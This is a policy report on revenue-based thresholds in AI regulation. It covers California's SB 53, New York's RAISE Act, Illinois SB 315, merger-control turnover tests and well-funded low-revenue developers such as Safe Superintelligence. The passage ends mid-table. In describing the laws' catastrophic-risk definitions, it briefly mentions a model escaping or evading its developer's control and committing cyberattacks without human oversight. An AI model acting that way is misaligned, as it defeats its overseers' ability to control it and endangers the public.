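# Revenue-based triggers and the oversight of AI developers with high capability and low revenue

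## What a regulatory trigger is, and how an AI developer can be capable before it earns

A revenue-based trigger is a condition in a law that makes a company's duties, or an authority's powers over it, depend on its sales. In many countries, the parties to a takeover must notify the competition authority only if their sales exceed set amounts, and several rules for online platforms and developers of advanced AI begin at a given level of annual revenue. Legislators use these triggers to spare small companies the cost of rules written for large ones. The approach suits AI development badly in one respect, because a developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on a very capable model before it sells anything. Several companies were in or near that position in late 2026, and legislators, investors and researchers disagree about whether the triggers should be based on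 revenue.

### Triggers, thresholds and proxies

A trigger is the condition that decides whether a law's duties or powers apply to a company, model or deal. If the condition is numerical, the threshold is the number a company has to reach or pass. Suppose a town orders a yearly fire inspection for every restaurant with more than 50 seats. The trigger is having more than 50 seats, and the threshold is 50. The town council is worried about how many people a fire could trap. That is hard to measure, so the council uses the number of seats, which is easy to measure, as a proxy.

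The rule is under-inclusive because it leaves out places its purpose would cover, such as a 40-seat cellar bar with one exit and a standing crowd. It is also over-inclusive because it includes places its purpose would not cover, such as a 60-seat open-air terrace. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. At 30 seats, the rule would cover the cellar bar but also many more harmless terraces. To reduce both errors at once, the council would need a better proxy, such as the number of people per exit.

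Legislators accept these errors because vague laws also cause problems. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that if a law's scope is unclear, some companies will comply when they need not, and others will unintentionally fail to comply. With a numerical threshold, a company can tell whether the law applies to it.

Many laws combine two triggers. If "or" joins them, a company that meets either one is covered, so the second trigger widens the law. Joining them with "and" narrows it, because a company must then meet both. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used "or" in one version and "and" in another. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 text covered any model that took more than a set amount of computation to train, or that could be expected to perform as well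 as such a model. The final text dropped the performance trigger and covered only models that exceeded the computation threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. A revenue trigger added with "and" would likewise only exempt developers that the law would otherwise cover.

### Three purposes, three kinds of failure

Merger control is the law under which competition authorities review takeovers and some partnerships, so that they can stop deals that would weaken competition. The usual trigger for a review is the turnover (the European legal term for revenue from sales, usually over one year) of the companies involved. In most industries a company with tiny sales has a tiny share of the market, so buying it changes little. The exception is a company that would have become a serious rival. If the trigger doesn't cover that deal, the buyer can acquire a future competitor, or gain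 a say in its decisions, without any authority reviewing it. Over the following years, prices rise and customers have fewer choices. An authority that can examine the deal afterwards can repair some of the damage, although separating two merged companies is difficult.

Rules for large platforms, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, restrain companies that many businesses and consumers depend on. These companies' power comes from their users. A developer with no customers has no such power, so a trigger that leaves it out is working as intended. If the developer grows, it will reach the threshold at about the time it gains that power.

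California and New York have passed laws against severe harm from AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This kind of harm does not have to grow with sales. A thief can copy an unreleased model, or something can go wrong while the developer uses it inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. A single event may be enough to cause severe harm, and the harm may be irreversible. Outsiders also know least about a model before its first sale. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that frontier models, the most advanced of their time, are likely to have abilities that nobody can readily predict before development, or even recognise immediately afterwards.

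So the harm from a gap in coverage, say two years in which a developer has a powerful model and no revenue, depends on the kind of law. Under a platform law, the gap does no harm. In merger control, it may let one important merger go unreviewed. Under a safety law, it could span the whole period in which oversight would have mattered. The harm from covering a developer unnecessarily also varies. An unnecessary merger filing means fees and some weeks of delay, while an unnecessary safety regime can burden a small research team for years over a model that poses little danger.

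### The case for counting revenue

Companies already calculate their revenue for their owners and the tax authorities, and outside auditors check the figure at larger companies. Accountants have settled rules for what counts as revenue, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a model is dangerous. If a regulator and a company disagree about whether sales passed $500 million, the dispute is about bookkeeping, and a court can settle it.

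Revenue also tracks commercial reach and the ability to pay for compliance, both of which legislators have reason to care about. Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz make the fullest case for this in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* They argue that revenue shows when a product has reached the market and people are using it, which they consider the point at which regulation makes most sense. A company that sells a lot can also afford a legal department or outside counsel. Appenzeller describes startups of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, that would be seriously delayed by writing a single impact report. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in the answer, since it owns stakes in startups that a revenue threshold would exempt. One is Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with no sales, whose joint announcement with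 NVIDIA lists Andreessen Horowitz among the laboratory's investors (NVIDIA, 2026).

The argument from reach is sound for harms that arise through a product, but it hardly applies to harms that need no customers. The argument from ability to pay is weakened by Appenzeller's own example of small teams, in some cases a couple of PhD students, that raise more than $100 million and spend a good part of it on training, at a scale some people would call frontier. These teams have money, but Appenzeller answers that they lack the organisation to deal with complicated rules, which is a fair point for a team of seven. It is much weaker for a company with billions in the bank, which can hire lawyers as easily as a company that earned the same sum from customers.

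A revenue trigger can also be over-inclusive. Appenzeller and Perault mention a company that reached $500 million in "annual run rate" after about 15 months with few employees, and they object that California's law would put it in the same class as Google and Microsoft. Run rate, or annualised revenue, is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or one quarter's multiplied by four. Startups tend to announce this number, but laws generally use annual revenue, the amount customers paid over a year. For a fast-growing company, run rate is much higher than annual revenue. A company with sales of $10 million in January that grow by $5 million every month ends the year with a run rate of $780 million and annual revenue of $450 million.

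Revenue is hard to dispute when an authority can demand a company's accounts. Private companies need not publish theirs, however, so a journalist or researcher may be unable to tell whether a developer has passed a revenue threshold. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, collected the public figures for the leading laboratories and called most of the revenue data "terrible", with estimates of Anthropic's 2024 revenue ranging from $200 million to $1 billion.

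### Training compute

The main alternative to revenue as a measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers carry out to train a model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The additions and multiplications this takes are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. A model with one trillion parameters, all used for every token, that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2×10^26 operations.

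The usual threshold is 10^26 operations in US laws and 10^25 in the EU. Appenzeller puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about four quadrillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take considerably longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Compute is also an indirect measure of risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that rules built on such layers easily drift from their purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target, because people work to satisfy it. Another is that better training methods yield more capability from the same number of operations. People also disagree about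 how to count operations when one company builds on another's model. But compute has one clear advantage over revenue, which is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas annual revenue is known only when the year is over.

Revenue is no more direct a measure of risk than compute is. It is a proxy for the number of customers, which is a proxy for the number of people a faulty or misused product could affect. This reasoning does not apply to a developer that has no product.

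### Why capability can come before sales

An AI developer raises capital, buys or rents chips, and trains and tests a model before it has anything to sell. Investors fund this work because they expect a good model to be worth far more than it cost. Heninger calculated that xAI had received about $22 billion in capital by September 2025. The company had at first projected revenue of $100 million for that year.

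Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake in SSI, and Nvidia's announcement describes it as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The companies did not disclose the price, but a person briefed on the deal told Reuters that it was $5 billion (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion at the time.

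Releasing a model does not necessarily bring in money either. Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released a model called Inkling in July 2026 and is not trying to earn money from it, according to Fortune (2026). The company's income comes from Tinker, a tool customers use to adapt AI models to their own needs. Other developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone can download and run it without paying the developer. A developer might also use its best model only for its own research.

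### The low-revenue developers of late 2026

A low-revenue developer here means one that has the money, staff or models to work at or near the frontier, but whose sales fall below whatever threshold is under discussion. The best single survey of such companies is *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, in which the forecasting company FutureSearch assesses startups that famous researchers have founded with very large sums. Most of the table below comes from it. The figures for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by a hedge fund, come from Heninger and date from 2025. Index scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that combines many benchmarks into one number.

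| Developer | Money raised | Latest reported revenue | Known training compute | On sale | Capability shown in public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | none | unknown | nothing | none | FutureSearch, Dina |
| Thinking Machines Lab | over $2 billion | run rate above $100 million (September 2026) | unknown | Tinker | Inkling ranked 13th of about 100 models at its debut | FutureSearch, Fortune |
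| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown; weights of Beam 1.0 released October 2026 | Beam 1.0 scored 30; the fifth-best model scored 54 | FutureSearch |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | unknown | unknown | no product yet | none known | FutureSearch |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown; text benchmarks do not suit its type of model | FutureSearch |
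| DeepSeek | about $420 million from its owner (to April 2025) | unknown; its own theoretical figure was $200 million | unknown for current models | paid access to its models | strong models with public weights | Heninger |

The sums raised are uncertain. For SSI, FutureSearch adds Nvidia's reported $5 billion to roughly $3 billion from earlier rounds, for a total of roughly $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025, and Nvidia later invested an undisclosed amount. In September 2026 the company was in talks about a further round. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put it at $1 billion or more, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put it at $5 billion to $6 billion. The table leaves this round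 out because the company was still preparing it in early November, according to Statsenko (2026) on the Russian business site rb.ru. The list is also growing. Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean founded in August 2026, raised $1.2 billion in its first round, according to a Financial Times report that AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relayed in December.

Revenue is known in only two of the six rows, and the figure for Thinking Machines is a run rate. FutureSearch estimates that the run rate was between $125 million and $175 million in the autumn of 2026, while some secondary accounts put it in the "hundreds of millions". Even the upper end of FutureSearch's estimate is about a third of the $500 million threshold in the US state laws.

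The compute column has the most gaps, although compute is the measure used in most AI safety laws. These companies mostly disclose electrical power or money. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, starting in early 2027, partly to train frontier models. Reflection AI rents capacity from SpaceX for $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch. Neither fact reveals how many operations went into a particular model. Inkling's published size of 975 billion parameters is not enough to estimate its compute either, because the model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The rule of thumb above needs the number used for each token, not the total. Outsiders have estimated the compute of some older DeepSeek models because the company published technical reports on them.

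The money column does not measure capability. SSI has more money than any other company in the table and has shown the least. By 14 November 2026 it had released no model, product, paper or demonstration in 29 months (FutureSearch, 2026), and an investor's talk of a launch in August had not led to one. Nvidia says it obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, which is some evidence of capability. But FutureSearch rightly treats the statement as a commercial partner's endorsement of a research direction, since no independent expert has assessed a model. DeepSeek had a small fraction of SSI's reported funding, but in January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests and which anyone could download and check. A law based only on money raised would rank these two companies in the wrong order.

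How much these developers matter depends partly on whether they will reach the frontier, and FutureSearch is doubtful. Its median forecast for SSI's first frontier model is April 2031. For Reflection AI it is October 2031, for Thinking Machines January 2032, and for Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs the second half of the 2030s. The ranges are wide, with SSI's running from November 2027 to July 2039. On this view, little is lost if a revenue trigger leaves out these companies, because they are years behind the leaders.

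This is only partly reassuring, because FutureSearch and the law define "frontier" differently. For FutureSearch, a frontier model is one of the best five in the world, or one that independent experts judge to be in that class, so the standard rises whenever the leaders improve. The threshold in the US state laws is fixed at 10^26 operations. A developer far behind the leaders can still exceed it, with a model that would have been the best in the world a few years earlier. That model may still be as dangerous as it would have been then, although defences may have improved since.

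The leading AI laboratories once combined high capability with low revenue, but they now earn far more than most thresholds require. OpenAI projected revenue of $12.7 billion for 2025, about 25 times the threshold in the state laws. Any gap in coverage concerns newcomers, developers that give their models away, and companies that choose not to sell.

### An example developer

Because the real companies disclose so little, an invented one is useful for comparing triggers. The example developer has these features:

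- It has no revenue.
- It has spent $1.2 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. Of this, $600 million fell in the last 12 months, including about $300 million on training.
- It has trained one model, with 2×10^26 operations, and uses it only inside the company.
- It has raised $2 billion from one large cloud company, which received a minority stake in return.
- It has no staff and no customers in Germany or the United Kingdom, two countries whose merger laws reach some deals that turnover tests leave out.

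None of these figures is extravagant by 2026 standards. SSI has raised about four times as much as the example developer, and two months of Reflection AI's rent would pay for the example developer's training. The training cost is also in proportion to the computation. When SB 1047 was under debate, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* put the price of a run of more than 10^26 operations above $100 million, and the example developer paid about three times that for twice as many operations. Nobody outside the company has tested the model, so outsiders can judge its capability only from the resources used to build it.

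## Revenue thresholds in frontier AI safety laws

The legislatures of three US states have passed bills that use the same two-part test, first of training compute and then of revenue, to decide how much the developer of a very advanced model must disclose. California adopted the test in September 2025 in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Illinois, both chambers have passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the three wholly exempts a developer without sales, but the heaviest duties and the fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

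### The two-part test

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer added later. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, directly or through intermediaries.

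The test counts all revenue, whatever its source. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer. The cloud company that invested $2 billion in the example developer holds a minority stake, so its revenue would not make the developer large unless that stake or another arrangement gave it control.

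The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company counts as large only after a delay. The company in the previous section's run-rate example, with revenue of $450 million for the year, would not count as large at any point in the following year, even though it would take in almost $1.2 billion that year if it kept growing at the same pace.

### What each group of developers must do

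All three texts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

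| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish a short report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to make contact | Summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Safety planning | Nothing | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
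| Internal use | Nothing | Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois), and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing more |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the company's own framework |
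| Staff who raise concerns (California, Illinois) | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Registration (New York, Illinois) | Nothing | File a statement naming the main owners and pay a share of the state's costs |
| Audit (Illinois) | Nothing | Hire an independent auditor every year, from 2028 at the earliest |
| Civil penalties for breaking the main rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York and Illinois, up to $3 million for repeat violations |

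A small frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but the penalty sections in all three texts name only large frontier developers. If a small developer does not report one, the attorney general needs some other law to fine it. The last row of the table therefore weakens the middle column considerably. The staff protections have more force. In California, an employee can sue over retaliation, and the employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent reasons for its actions. New York's amended text has no such protections.

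The example developer has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, so it is a frontier developer, but it is not a large frontier developer because it has no revenue. It does not have to produce a release report, because it has released nothing. It must report critical safety incidents, but theft of its model's weights would count as one only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to report any theft of model weights, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The example developer also has no duty to tell the state about the risks of internal use, although it uses its model only internally.

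### New York's compute-cost test did not survive

Summaries of the RAISE Act differ on its size test because New York enacted two versions within four months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it in the new year. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

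The December version applied to "large developers", which Collier, Giblin and colleagues at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describe as companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train models that used more than 10^26 operations. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* also summarises the December text and warns that changes are coming. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's law in defining which models it covers.

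New York's amended text repeals the original article and inserts a new one that defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The new article has no compute-cost test, so any summary that still mentions one describes the repealed version.

This was a large change for low-revenue developers. The example developer has spent about $300 million on training. If at least a third of that went to computing, the December text would have classed it as a large developer and given it the full set of duties. Under the amended text, it has only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million, which may never happen.

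### How California arrived at $500 million

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had also tried to spare small companies with his earlier bill, SB 1047, which came to cover only models that cost at least $100 million to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said at the time, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

SB 53 had no revenue test when it reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. Its duties applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's analysis for that month's hearing, records that Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller startups. It cites a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier as a precedent for the figure.

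The analysis presents the revenue test as a response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group had called compute an imperfect measure, best used as a simple first filter. But its report was at least as critical of tests based on company size, such as the revenue test the committee adopted. It called them "generally undesirable" because small organisations such as DeepSeek can develop influential and possibly dangerous models, and because such tests can also bring in big companies from other industries that are only exploring AI.

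On September 5, further amendments raised the figure to $500 million. A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", without identifying who requested it. Wiener told a hearing that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. His communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions had included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The director also said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked with the trade association TechNet. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

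In their public letters, neither industry groups nor Anthropic asked for $500 million, so the origin of the figure remains unknown. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly objected to any size test and wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size". Trade groups that speak for large companies have an obvious interest in making smaller rivals bear the same costs. Anthropic supported the bill and praised its exemptions for smaller companies, though these exemptions would help its competitors more than itself.

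The September amendments eased the rules for some smaller companies but added duties for others. The July version placed no duties on frontier developers with less than $100 million in revenue. The September version gave every frontier developer the basic duties and reserved the rest for those with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million therefore faced lighter rules than in July, while those below $100 million, like the example developer, went from no duties to a few.

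The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from June 2026, went further than any of the states by entirely excluding frontier developers with less than $50 million in revenue. Under such a rule, the example developer and Safe Superintelligence would have no obligations, including incident reporting. Thinking Machines Lab, with its run rate above $100 million, would probably have too much revenue to be excluded. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, bases its threshold on development spending instead, an approach that a later section examines.

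### Testing the threshold on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The early years of today's leading developers give some idea of how long a $500 million threshold leaves a successful company in the lower tier. The comparison below identifies the first year in which each company's revenue for the previous calendar year exceeded $500 million. It applies only the revenue part of the legal test, mostly to years before any of these laws existed. Many of the models involved took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the laws would not have applied to them whatever their developer's revenue.

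Several of the annual revenue figures are estimates, because the companies usually announced run rates. If a run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from *a* at the start of a year to *b* at the end, revenue for that year is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described growth from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024. The formula gives about $390 million in revenue for that year.

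The same method gives an estimate of about $780 million for OpenAI's 2023 revenue. In September 2024, the New York Times reported that the company's monthly revenue had reached $300 million, 18 times its level at the start of 2023. That implies a starting run rate of about $200 million a year. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said the run rate was about $2 billion at the end of 2023. The table mostly uses model release dates because developers rarely disclose training dates.

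| Developer | Year | Revenue in the previous year | Models | Over $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2022 | no public figure, but small | GPT-4 (trained; released 2023) | no |
| OpenAI | 2023 | about $28 million | GPT-4 (released) | no |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $780 million (estimate) | GPT-4o, o1 | yes |
| Anthropic | 2023 | close to zero | Claude, Claude 2 | no |
| Anthropic | 2024 | under $100 million | Claude 3, Claude 3.5 | no |
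| Anthropic | 2025 | about $390 million (estimate) | Claude 4 | probably not |
| Anthropic | 2026 | over $3 billion (estimate) | later Claude models | yes |
| xAI | 2024 | close to zero; billions with X | Grok 2 | only with X |
| xAI | 2025 | no reliable figure; billions with X | Grok 3, Grok 4 | only with X |
| xAI | 2026 | at first projected at $100 million; billions with X | later Grok models | yes, with X |

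OpenAI would first have counted as a large developer in 2024. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about 16 months it had the model that would lead the field while still below the revenue threshold. A rule like the one in the draft Great American AI Act would not have covered OpenAI at all in the year it released GPT-4, because of its $28 million in revenue.

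Anthropic's date is less certain. Heninger collected estimates of its 2024 revenue that fall on both sides of the threshold. The highest, $1 billion, looks like the year-end run rate, and the calculation above suggests that actual revenue was under $500 million. In that case, Anthropic would first have counted as large in 2026, its fourth year of selling models. Under the July version's $100 million threshold, it would have counted as large in 2025. The lower threshold would not have changed OpenAI's date.

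This small difference is typical of companies that grow so fast. A company whose revenue rises tenfold a year goes from $100 million to $500 million in about eight months. The long argument over the threshold mattered little for companies like these, and not at all for a developer with no sales.

xAI has counted as large since March 2025, when it merged with the social network X (formerly Twitter), because the affiliate rule adds X's advertising and subscription revenue to its own. Twitter had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2021, its last full year as a public company, and even if four-fifths of that had disappeared, X would still have brought in twice the threshold. xAI may have been large even before the merger. Elon Musk owned X when he founded xAI in 2023, and if he controlled both companies, they were affiliates from the start.

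xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a month before its merger with the social network X. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the model took several times 10^26 operations to train. It is the only model in the table that clearly passed the compute threshold while its developer's own revenue was probably far below $500 million. Had SB 53 been in force, xAI's duties would have depended on whether it and X were under common control. An independent company with the same model and revenue would have had only the basic duties.

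All three companies grew quickly, so the test measures the gap for developers that succeed commercially, which lasts a year or two after their first leading model. The test is weak evidence about a company such as Safe Superintelligence, whose gap lasts as long as it chooses not to sell.

### The investors' case for revenue

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for revenue thresholds on the grounds of reach and ability to pay, and also because nobody can reliably say what a model cost. One company may do the initial training, another may fine-tune the result, and a third may train a small model on a large one's answers. They give the example of a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the output of another DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000 and that all the research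 behind the model at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. Legislators who set a cost threshold have to decide which of these costs to count, whereas a company's revenue is a single number in its accounts.

They also hold that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. A revenue threshold fits this view because a company reaches it only by selling something. They warn that a low threshold would still catch startups, and object to a Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million. They mention as possible models a $550 billion cut-off from a congressional bill on dominant online platforms and a $100 billion revenue threshold from a Texas proposal. The Texas threshold is about eight times the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025, so a safety law that used it would have left out OpenAI as well as the startups.

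Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would gain from such rules through its stakes in startups, but the point about costs is still a good one, at least for models that several companies build in stages. It is weaker for a developer that trains its own model from scratch and pays the full cost. It also does little to support the state laws, which add a revenue test to the compute test instead of replacing it. A developer still has to count operations to learn whether it is a frontier developer.

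Anthropic's letter on SB 53 gives another reason for lighter rules, which is that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". This may well be true of small companies in general, but it doesn't justify lighter duties here, because the revenue test only matters for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have started to. The only remaining reason is the cost of compliance, which is small compared with the $300 million that the example developer spent on training.

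### Chilson's objections

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, also criticises the threshold in *More on SB 53* (2025), though he thinks the risks are small and the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of any size. He argues that the exemption makes no sense if legislators do believe in the risks, because a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He sees the exemption as a concession made to build a coalition, and he advises companies that rely on it to expect it to shrink or disappear.

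A developer's low revenue does not make its model less able to help someone make a weapon, or make the model's weights harder to steal. A company with little money may even protect them worse.

The trade groups used a poor example, DeepSeek, to make a similar argument. They wrote that it shows how small organisations can develop risky models, and that SB 53 would miss such models because of its revenue test. But SB 53 would miss DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, even without the revenue test, because V3 falls below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. (A later section discusses whether 10^26 is the right threshold.) A better example would be a company that passes the compute threshold but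 sells little, such as xAI when it released Grok 3, if X's revenue did not count towards xAI's.

Chilson also objects that the revenue test counts sales unrelated to AI. He cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, and says that SB 53 slightly discourages them from building their own frontier models. He concedes that almost all of them will license a model instead, because building one is so expensive. The law also applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a bank that can pay for that can afford to write a safety framework.

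Counting all revenue also has a better defence, because without it a wealthy company could put its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales and escape the heavier duties. Chilson notes that size thresholds can encourage large buyers to hand regulated work to smaller, exempt companies. The affiliate rule prevents this only where the large company controls the smaller one. A cloud company could still take a minority stake in an independent laboratory, pay it to train a model and use the results, and the laboratory would remain in the lower tier.

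His remaining objection is that when a rule's costs begin at an exact size, some companies will stay just below it. Chilson mentions France, where many labour rules begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. Some productive firms were evidently staying small to avoid the rules. By fitting an economic model to this pattern, they estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and cost the country 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

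The study is good evidence that size thresholds can distort growth, but the effect is likely to be much weaker for frontier developers. A French firm can avoid an ongoing cost by not hiring a 50th employee. An AI company with $499 million in revenue would have to turn away customers to stay below $500 million, and investors who expect it to multiply its sales within a year would probably object. It would also save little, because California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of $500 million, and the cost of writing a safety framework does not rise in proportion to sales. Illinois's yearly audits will raise the cost of crossing the threshold, though probably not enough to make a company give up growth. A company near the threshold in December might still delay a contract until January.

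### The legislature's own doubts

The California Legislature knew when it passed SB 53 that size was an imperfect measure. It wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That phrase describes companies that are both small and behind, but the law's revenue test checks only whether they are small. The Legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

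This amounts to waiting to see whether the behaviour of small frontier developers calls for a new law, which is reasonable if the state can observe that behaviour. The current law makes this difficult because it does not require these developers to publish a safety framework or tell the state what they have found about the risks of internal use. Unless an employee speaks up or an incident injures someone, California may learn very little about them.

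SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, including the revenue test. The department used its web page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, to invite public comments until June 1, 2026. It must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Revenue does well on the first two, since a company knows its sales for the previous year soon after the year ends, but badly on the third, because private companies need not publish their accounts.

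The instructions for the review also require the department to define large frontier developers so that the term covers "well-resourced" ones, an aim the present test does not quite meet. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $8 billion, is well-resourced by any ordinary meaning, but under the present definition it cannot count as a large developer unless a company with sales controls it.

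## Turnover and market-share tests in merger control

Revenue affects how much a developer must disclose under the state AI safety laws, but in merger control it often determines whether an authority may review a deal at all. The authority must have this legal power, called jurisdiction, before it can assess whether the deal would harm competition. Jurisdiction has two requirements. First, one company must take over another or gain enough influence over it. Second, the companies must be big enough, which usually means that their turnover or market share passes a threshold. A revenue trigger can have missed a deal only if the deal failed the second requirement.

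### The EU and UK tests

The European Commission reviews a deal only if it gives one or more companies lasting control of another, meaning the ability to exercise "decisive influence" over it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives only "material influence", the ability to affect a company's strategy and commercial aims but not to dictate them. The two higher levels are de facto control, where an investor determines the company's policy in practice, and full legal control. The CMA can also review a move from one level to a higher one.

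Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* explains that a deal giving one company at least material influence over another must also meet at least one of three size tests. The table shows these tests and their EU counterparts.

| Test | Requirement | Can a target with no sales meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, main test | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two companies | Only if two or more large companies take joint control |
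| EU, alternative test | Combined worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion; EU turnover above €100 million for each of at least two companies; and, in each of at least three member states, combined turnover above €100 million and turnover above €25 million for each of at least two companies | Only if two or more large companies take joint control |
| UK turnover test | Target's UK turnover above £70 million until the end of 2024, and above £100 million since | No |
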